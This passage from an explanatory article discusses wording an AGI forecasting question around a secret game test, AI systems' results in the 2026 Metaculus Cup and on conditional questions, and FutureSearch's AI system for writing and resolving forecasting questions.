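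| Verification | Metaculus names the judges when the question opens. They may not bet on the outcome or work for an AI developer. They publish recordings and every input, so that others can replay the runs. |
| Date | The system meets the condition on the day its second successful run ends. |
| Nobody runs the test | Each January, the judges test three publicly available systems. If they miss two Januaries in a row, administrators annul the question. |

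The new rooms deal with prior exposure, because a memorised walkthrough is of little use in them. They also let the developer keep its training data private. Outsiders couldn't check a ban on training with the original game, which is the same problem the old SAT rule had.

Requiring a system to succeed in at least two of three runs makes luck less important. A system that succeeds in a fifth of its runs would succeed at least once in three runs about 49% of the time, but at least twice only 10% of the time. A system that succeeds in nine runs out of ten would meet the two-in-three requirement 97% of the time.

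With the January test, the question no longer depends on a company's interest in an old video game, but someone has to pay for the test. Astra's *Portal* run cost $571, so nine runs at that price would come to about $5,100, plus the judges' time and the new version of the game. Someone would also have to test Astra again, because its September run used the original rooms and wouldn't count under this wording.

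The rewritten question still doesn't measure reflexes, because the game waits for the player. A developer could also train a system on thousands of rearranged versions of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a pass might show skill at one kind of maze rather than the ability to learn any unfamiliar game. The judges could choose a different secret game each year, but they would then have to show that the games were equally hard.

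Better wording also doesn't make the condition a better test of whether a system could do most jobs, and it makes the condition several times longer. If all four conditions were this long, even fewer people would read them, and "weakly general AI" would still be in the headline.

### AI forecasters

On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, a Forecasting Research Institute analysis had suggested that AI systems matched superforecasters on the institute's regularly updated set of questions.

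AI makes it cheap to test a question before publishing it. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, forecasts on 20 wordings of a question would cost $100. An author could change one detail at a time, such as whether a player may pause the game, and see how far the predicted date moves. A large shift would show that the detail needs to be prominent. However, the test would only show how the model interprets the wording, and human forecasters might still base their answers on the headline.

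The Cup covered only four months, so its results offer little evidence about AGI dates. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The model's long-term predictions became more consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate.

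AI systems seem to be weak at conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now using a clone of the strategy game *Civilization* to study cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real election or AI law.

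AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI solved one in September. Telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't help much, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

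### AI as a question writer

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a question its AI forecasters can't answer properly. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they might come months apart. A language model can often find this kind of ambiguity if asked to invent awkward cases and settle each one.

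In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch tested a system that writes whole questions. AI agents turned news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents checked whether each draft was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

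A human expert checked 100 of the system's questions after they were due to resolve and found three that needed to be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4% for the whole set, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. But the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Its questions also covered less than three months, so sources had little time to disappear. None of the 12 topic groups was about AI progress, so the result is weak evidence that the system could write a good AGI question.

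AI agents also resolved the questions and were right about 95% of the time. They had trouble using databases that require a search form and showing that an obscure event had not happened. They identified only one of the three questions that needed to be annulled. This is a serious weakness for AGI questions, where the hardest part may be recognising that the criteria don't cover what happened.
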